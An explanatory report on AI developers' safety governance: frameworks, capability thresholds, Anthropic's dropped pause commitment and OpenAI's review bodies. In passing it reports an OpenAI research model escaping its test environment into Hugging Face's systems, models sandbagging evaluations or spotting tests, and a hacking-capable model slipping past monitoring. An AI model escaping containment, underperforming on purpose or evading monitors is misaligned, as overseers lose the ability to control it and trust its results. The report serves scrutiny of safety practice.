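# How the major AI developers govern safety: institutional review, product-level filtering and minimal constraints

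## What safety governance at an AI developer consists of

Safety governance at an AI developer is the set of rules, people and procedures by which the company decides whether a model is safe enough to keep training, give to its own staff or release. It also covers what the company does when such a decision turns out badly. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A growing number of laws cover these models, but the developer still runs most of the tests, sees the results first and decides on release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's judgement that a model's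 risks are acceptable.

Eight developers show how widely practice varies. Anthropic is a privately held public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It sells access to its Claude models but does not release their weights, the numerical parameters set during training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees it. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), the foundation can halt a release. OpenAI has published the weights of a few smaller models but not those of its leading ones. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which is part of the publicly traded company Alphabet. It offers its Gemini models as a service and its smaller Gemma models for download. Microsoft, also publicly traded, sells access through its cloud to its own models, some of which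 anyone can download, and to models from OpenAI and other companies. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It offers its Grok models in its own app and on the social network X, and has published the weights of older versions.

The remaining three have relied more on open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, so the developer cannot recall them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is publicly traded, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. It became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models and later turned to closed models as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes the weights of its main models. Mistral, a private company in Paris with outside investors, publishes the weights of many of its models and sells others as a service.

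### The life of a model

Developers can first influence what a model will be able to do when their staff collect and clean the text, images and code used to train it, because they can leave out material that would teach it something dangerous. The next stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This takes weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little of the polish of a product. A company can decline to start a pretraining run, postpone it, or stop it if tests on a partly trained version raise concerns. Each of these choices costs money because the company pays for the chips even when they are idle.

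Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Staff train it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's outputs and training reinforces whatever scored highly. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. A company that scrutinized only pretraining would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model dangerous.

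OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company gave two reasons: one of its research models had broken out of its test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's own rules. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an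 activity is acceptably safe, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, usually comes before public release. A model used internally may have access that no customer could give it. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal use also shows a developer what its tests overlooked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

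Testing continues throughout this process and increases before launch. Evaluations are standard tests of what a model can do. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers to look for weaknesses. Neither method establishes much on its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some of the company's quicker tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability but cannot establish that a model has reached it, so the company adds expert red-teaming and slower outside evaluations. It also treats a single measurement as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to elicit that ability. Models now also distinguish tests from real use more often, which Bengio and colleagues count among the reasons dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment.

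Before launch, the developer also builds the model into a product with a chat window, access to tools and often a classifier, a model that flags or blocks forbidden inputs or outputs. Launch is the best-known release gate, a point at which a model may not go further until a named person or body approves. Besides approving or refusing a full release, a company can open the model to a small group first, offer it only through an online service that it controls, or ask users to prove who they are. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release a version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

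After launch, the developer watches how people use the model, retrains it, changes its instructions and connects it to new tools. If it has not released the weights, it can tighten a filter within hours, close accounts, or withdraw a model or update and restore an earlier version (a rollback). With an open-weight model, it can publish a better version, but people may not switch to it. Each update is a small launch, so the company has to decide how much of the original review to repeat.

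OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) condenses this sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review between phases, and that the company relies on different protections in each phase. During training, OpenAI cannot yet trust the model to behave, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. Once millions of people are using the model, isolation is no longer possible, and the company relies more on the model's own training, classifiers and investigations after the fact.

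### Severe risks and everyday harms

Developers worry about two different kinds of damage. The first is severe risks, which are risks of mass casualties or enormous losses. These could come from a model that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, one that carries out large cyberattacks, or one that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down (loss of control). OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

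Everyday product harms happen to one person at a time, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself or feeds a user's delusions, or when someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine developers, describes in its introduction a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, Google and others over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Under a definition like OpenAI's, even hundreds of such deaths would not count as a severe risk, because each is a separate incident.

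Companies often govern severe risks and everyday harms through different channels. They address severe risks mainly through a safety framework, a published document on how the developer assesses and limits them. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues observe that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis. The teams that write usage policies, run the filters and answer complaints tend to handle everyday harms. OpenAI's *Safety* news page, for example, lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, dated 30 October 2026, as a publication separate from the frameworks.

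A reasonable argument for the split is that a developer can test before launch whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, whereas the effect of a months-long conversation on a lonely user is much harder to reproduce in a test. But the two sides overlap. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, among its severe risks, but says that monitoring after release, the kind of remedy a product team uses, may handle it better than testing beforehand. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes child sexual exploitation in its framework, and the chipmaker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale.

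Doing well on one kind of harm is also weak evidence of doing well on the other. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Meta a C- for its safety framework and DeepSeek an F, but it gave both a D- on current harms. The comparison is rough because the current-harms grade also covers privacy and military use.

### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not DeepSeek or Mistral. All twelve described safeguards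 for released models, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. In 2026 California began to require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to meet both the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice.

### Three styles of governance

A published framework reveals little about how a company behaves when a model is ready and a competitor has just launched. Four questions are more informative: who decides, on what evidence, at which point in the model's life, and what happens when something goes wrong. The answers fall roughly into three styles. Under institutional review, named bodies assess a model against written rules and can hold it back. Under product-level filtering, the company releases the model and limits harm through refusals, classifiers,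 monitoring and access rules. Under minimal constraints, the company does little formal review, uses few filters, and relies on users, law and later fixes.

| | Institutional review | Product-level filtering | Minimal constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A named body with the power to hold a model back | The teams that run the product and its filters | Whoever manages the release, and afterwards the users |
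| On what evidence | Tests against written thresholds, and an assessment of the remaining risk | Flagged requests, reports of abuse, attacks on the filters | Mostly ordinary performance tests, then public complaints |
| At which point | Before further training, internal deployment or launch | During use, request by request | Mostly after release |
| When something goes wrong | The body halts the work or demands stronger safeguards | Staff tighten a filter, close accounts or restrict a feature | Users and courts react, and the company may issue a fix |

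This division is for analysis; companies do not describe themselves in these terms, and most combine the styles. Review and filtering are hard to separate, because a reviewing body usually has to judge a model together with its filters. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model until its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, is acceptable. Better filters can therefore lead reviewers to approve a model they would otherwise have rejected. A company that governs by filtering alone has the same filters but nobody responsible for delaying a model when the filters are inadequate.

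A company's documents do not by themselves show how it governs safety. METR counts xAI among the nine developers whose frameworks set conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to June 2026, found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding. If that is right, xAI has the documents of institutional review but operates much closer to minimal constraints when it launches a model. Mistral had no full safety framework when the institute's index appeared, but Bengio and colleagues list it among the signatories of the European code of practice, which covers risk assessment and incident reporting for the most advanced models.

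The style can also vary within one company. A developer may hold its flagship model for weeks of review, run it behind classifiers, and in the same month release a smaller model for anyone to download, so the four questions are better asked about a particular release than about a company.

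## The written thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

In a safety framework, a company usually promises that if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. Keeping that promise requires describing the ability, testing for it, choosing the protections and judging whether the remaining danger is tolerable, and at each step the company has some room to decide in its own favour.

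### From threat model to residual risk

The work begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a disaster, including who would use it, what they would do with it, and where in the process it would make the difference. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, the company regularly tests for a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must have a plausible path to harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the outcome must be severe, out of reach without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The company returned to the subject thirteen months later, when it included manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote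 to satisfy new laws. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation there exploratory and has set no levels for it.

A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a model would add too much to the danger. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the novice could have managed with the tools available in 2021. One of the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. The fixed dates matter because if a company compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every release would make the next one look less dangerous.

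OpenAI then tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, since a determined attacker would find a way past the refusals, and gives it the best tools available. Each automated test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Reviewers who want more evidence can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, staff must either find a test method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability. OpenAI describes the final determination as a holistic judgement of all the evidence, and none of these results settles it automatically.

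Because tests can miss things, companies add a safety margin. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin, measured by how far a model had been scaled up, between the models it tested and a dangerous level of ability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with informal estimates. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

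Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards to match. It plans separately for malicious users and for models that cause harm on their own initiative. To guard against malicious users, it can rely on refusals that withstand attack, monitoring that catches abuse quickly, or access limited to people it trusts. For harm the model might initiate, OpenAI has to argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it has no channel through which to do damage. Staff must specify how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach.

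OpenAI's promise is vague about residual risk, the risk that remains after these steps. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) objects that the company does not state what level of assurance it needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two reviewers could read the same test results, disagree about whether to release the model, and both be following the rules. OpenAI's newer framework improves on this a little by requiring the company to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A later reviewer can check the reasoning, but the framework still does not define an acceptable level of risk.

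### OpenAI's two sets of levels

OpenAI currently works with both frameworks, its own and the one written for regulators. For cyberattacks, the levels in the two documents correspond closely.

| Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires under the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterpart | Tier 1 | Offers help equivalent to public resources, or material help with attacks that use known methods | No specific safeguards |
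| High | Tier 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Strong security, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards |

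A High model makes existing threats more frequent or easier to carry out, whereas a Critical model creates an unprecedented threat. Because of this difference, OpenAI lets development of High models continue while it prepares the safeguards for release, but requires safeguards for Critical models even if it never intends to release them. In the legal framework, OpenAI describes each tier and gives examples but attaches no such requirements to the tiers. It separately promises to fit its protections to the model and to withhold the model if the residual risk is too high.

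The two frameworks differ much more in how they define severe harm. The Preparedness Framework reserves the term for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework follows California's legal definition and sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion. Although the money figures are at least a hundredfold apart, both frameworks describe the highest cyber level in practically identical words. The lower figures therefore widen the range of disasters that OpenAI has to consider, but they seem unlikely to change its verdict on a particular model. An attack that cost $5 billion would count as severe only under the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI would test the model for the same abilities under either framework.

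A more practical problem is that OpenAI reached its highest level before publishing the rules for that level. In April 2025 the company expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. When it classed Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had told reporters that it was rewriting the document. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and it does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December. A written threshold is supposed to settle in advance what a company must do when it is under pressure to launch. The existing framework required OpenAI to stop until it had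 a standard, but OpenAI still had to write that standard while the model was waiting.

### How Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy is the oldest of these frameworks and has changed the most. The original version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping the right measures would become clearer with time.

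Several requirements loosened over the next two years. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval forced teams to test often instead of testing well. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and asked staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025, it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, the same month it first activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

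Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are good. On insiders, for example, it argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. A widely shared trick for defeating its filters would make that happen more easily than theft by one of a few employees. Not every revision loosened the policy, either. The March 2025 version added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. But Anthropic often changed a requirement shortly before or after it became inconvenient. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in the same announcement it doubled the time allowed.

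Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further and ended the general commitment to pause. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed the company to build better classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, and that other developers had adopted similar frameworks. It also said that three things had gone badly.

It proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether it was. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are already available. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway as a precaution, but such uncertain evidence did little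 to persuade other companies or governments to act.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to provide the protections the higher levels called for. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND judged its strictest standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to guarantee that it complied, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

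These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says explicitly that these are not hard commitments, but it publicly grades itself against them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk, and must admit when a model poses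 a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic still uses thresholds, but in a different role. It now lists four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could carry out sabotage while people rely heavily on them, and the automation of research. For each, a table sets out Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, which can differ widely. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results. It makes a firmer promise for known chemical and biological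 weapons, which is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The table has no separate row for cyberattacks, the risk that led OpenAI to suspend some of its work in August 2026.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but two changed the definition of automated research, on which several of the company's other duties depend. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and the policy itself requires an outside review of the Risk Report only for such models, and only if Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. Version 3.4 clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress does not accelerate because other factors slow it down. That is defensible if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could do an enormous share of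 Anthropic's research without triggering the extra duties.

### Was the commitment ever binding?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the policy's new version, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky expects people to be upset at the move away from hard commitments. He replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thinks it had been easy to believe, mistakenly, that Anthropic was making commitments it could not revise.

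He is right about the text, but this is a rather awkward defence. If outsiders, and presumably some employees, believed that Anthropic would pause, the company benefited from that belief for more than two years. A promise that its maker can revise is still worth something, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, raised a different worry in *Time* magazine when version 3.0 came out: without fixed thresholds, the danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic could describe each small increase accurately in a Risk Report every few months and justify it by comparison with the one before.

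Anthropic's own account also gives some support to the critics. The company says the old policy forced it to build classifiers that it might otherwise have built later or less well, and those classifiers were a condition of launching a model. It expects the Roadmap to push it in the same way. By early April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals, launching a set of research projects and completing an internal report on data retention, but neither goal required it to hold back a finished product until its protections worked.

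On the other hand, Anthropic might not have kept its old commitment once doing so became expensive. A company that believes pausing would make the world less safe will probably look for a reading of its rules that lets it continue, and vague thresholds make one easy to find. If so, Anthropic has replaced a promise it would have evaded with a weaker one it may keep. The disagreement is about whether a pause by one leading company would lead the others to slow down too, or whether that company would only fall behind. Nobody has tested this with a long pause. Anthropic has kept the option of pausing, and since version 3.1 it has stated explicitly that it may stop development whenever it sees fit.

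### What the other developers promise

The frameworks that five other large developers published in 2025 follow the same basic pattern. They differ mainly in what they cover and in what happens when a threshold is crossed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also covers models that might resist human control. Staff run tests designed to alert them before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally. For advanced AI research abilities, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use.

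Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and rates a model's risk from low to critical. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Amazon, which develops the Nova models, promised less in its own framework that month. It commits not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research without appropriate safeguards, but leaves development largely to its own discretion.

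Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to particular catastrophes, such as the spread of a new biological weapon. Meta stops development if the model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios, and withholds release if the model would bring someone significantly closer to carrying one out. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping development easier to stay below over time, because a model no longer meets it once another developer's model or a free tool can do the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by comparing their models with the tools of a fixed year.

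xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 looks the most exact of all. For dangerous requests about weapons and cyberattacks, xAI set a limit on how often the model may answer: fewer than one request in twenty. To address loss of control, it required the model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Both figures are easy to check, but neither measures how dangerous the model's abilities are. A model that could design a new pathogen and one that could not would face the same limit on answers, and a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

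### Clauses about competitors

Several companies' rules include Anthropic's argument about rivals, in stronger or weaker forms. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That caveat lets a company reasonably claim to be following its framework almost regardless of what it does.

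OpenAI is more specific. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and publish information to support that claim. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. However, the standard then depends on the least careful developer. OpenAI could relax its rules considerably and still show that it was more protective than a company with hardly any.

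Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's clauses can also require it to do more. One applies when Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work until it can, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their protections, delaying its work if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better protection that is feasible for Anthropic, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up but need not delay its work.

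None of this covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't have to wait in that case. It can proceed on the ground that its models add little to a danger that would exist anyway, provided it publishes its reasoning about competitors and describes what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve. These conditions make the decision more visible and harder to take casually, but they still allow Anthropic to proceed at a level of risk it has itself called high.

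A common standard is the obvious remedy, since each company makes some of its caution depend on what the others do. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and dated 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Until companies or governments agree on a standard, the competitor clauses apply in a market where every company can point to another that is doing less.

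### Words, numbers and a scoring of the frameworks

Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, such as "meaningful" help to a "novice". The main exceptions concern AI research, where progress is at least partly measurable. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, the threshold year would multiply it by about 81 (nine times nine).

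Numerical thresholds like these are harder to dispute, but they can trigger too late. A company that waits until it has observed several months of greatly accelerated progress will have gone through those months without the safeguards it needed. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, and Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects but has not yet seen. The companies must use judgement to decide whether these added conditions are met, although the numbers were meant to replace that judgement.

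A company would bind itself most firmly by stating the highest probability of a given disaster that it will accept over a given period. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants use such limits. OpenAI states how many deaths or how much financial loss it considers severe, but not how likely such an event may be before it must hold a model back. That probability would be hard to estimate precisely for a technology with so short a record, and a false number might be worse than none. But a company that publishes even a rough limit has to explain itself when its own estimate exceeds it.

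The absence of such limits was one of the main findings of *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52 percent if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. Companies could therefore make up a good part of the shortfall by copying one another, but the rest would require practices that none of them had.

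Besides the missing limits on risk, the most serious gaps were that companies generally did not specify the level of ability at which they would pause development, and did not search systematically for risks they had not yet thought of. A low score does not prove that a company is careless, because the researchers graded what it had written down, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. The choice of standard also matters, because a framework for a new technology will compare poorly with the rules for nuclear power, which engineers and regulators have refined over decades. But the choice of standard does not easily explain the finding about pauses, since these frameworks began with the idea of stopping at a dangerous level of ability. The study appeared in December 2025, and within three months Anthropic had removed its general commitment to pause.

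## Who reviews a model and who approves its launch

When a threshold depends on words such as "meaningful" help, someone has to decide the hard cases. Companies differ in who decides, and in whether the people who examine a model can stop its launch or only advise against it.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer wants to launch a new frontier model in two weeks because a competitor launched one last week. The model scores slightly above the warning level the company had set for an automated biology test. Some of the experts who probed the model think it would help a novice produce a known pathogen, and others think the novice would still fail in the laboratory. The company has filters from its previous model, but nobody has tested them on this one.

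### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the model would go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of company leaders. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release, as well as any major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer fit. Minor updates need review only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. In unclear cases, SAG decides whether the framework applies, one of the few questions on which its decision is final.

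Staff first compile a Capabilities Report with the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. SAG can then find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The framework describes a negative finding for models that stayed below the warning level on the automated tests, so it would fit poorly here. Deeper research could mean a laboratory study, which would take more than two weeks. SAG will most likely treat the model as High in biology because it cannot rule out that level of capability, as OpenAI has done before.

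A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the information. OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one launch to the next, so the old filters are a reasonable starting point, but it would have to state in the report that nobody had tried them on the new model. SAG may ask outside specialists for an opinion. It also considers what other companies' models already make possible, so the competitor's launch could be evidence in the assessment as well as a source of pressure.

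SAG can then recommend launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a different kind of launch. For instance, it might propose giving detailed answers about pathogens only to verified researchers. Under the framework, SAG should make its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice for any reviewer, but it also means SAG starts by looking for a way to launch.

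OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Either can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf. Either can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a launch could go ahead while the group was still waiting for evidence.

The company's leadership also appoints SAG's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. It also lets leadership replace an inconvenient member when their term ends, without dismissing them.

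A committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI documents SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendations. Those recommendations also feed into the written justification of the remaining risk that OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework requires. There would therefore be a written record if the chief executive overruled SAG, but OpenAI does not specifically promise to tell the public when this happens. For launch decisions, the newer framework refers back to the same rules that allow the chief executive to overrule SAG, so doing so would comply with the rules unless OpenAI changes them when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework.

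### Was the preparedness team disbanded?

SAG depends for its information on the people who test the models and write the reports. OpenAI set up SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team together when it published the first version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023). In the summer of 2026, it became unclear whether that team still existed.

In a wider reorganisation, OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, Stan (2026) reported on 11 July in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's own models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biology and cyberattacks, according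 to the newspaper's account as retold in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, on 18 August. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added this response. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

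The two accounts both describe specialists who are each responsible for one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team. The arrangement was not entirely new, since in 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams.

Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain has it. The lack of such a team might make little difference for the hypothetical model, because a biology lead could assess a biology result. It would matter more for a model whose abilities are dangerous in combination. OpenAI warns that a model good at both hacking and long independent work might get around the company's monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. Someone has to look for that, and a person responsible for a single subject is less likely to find it.

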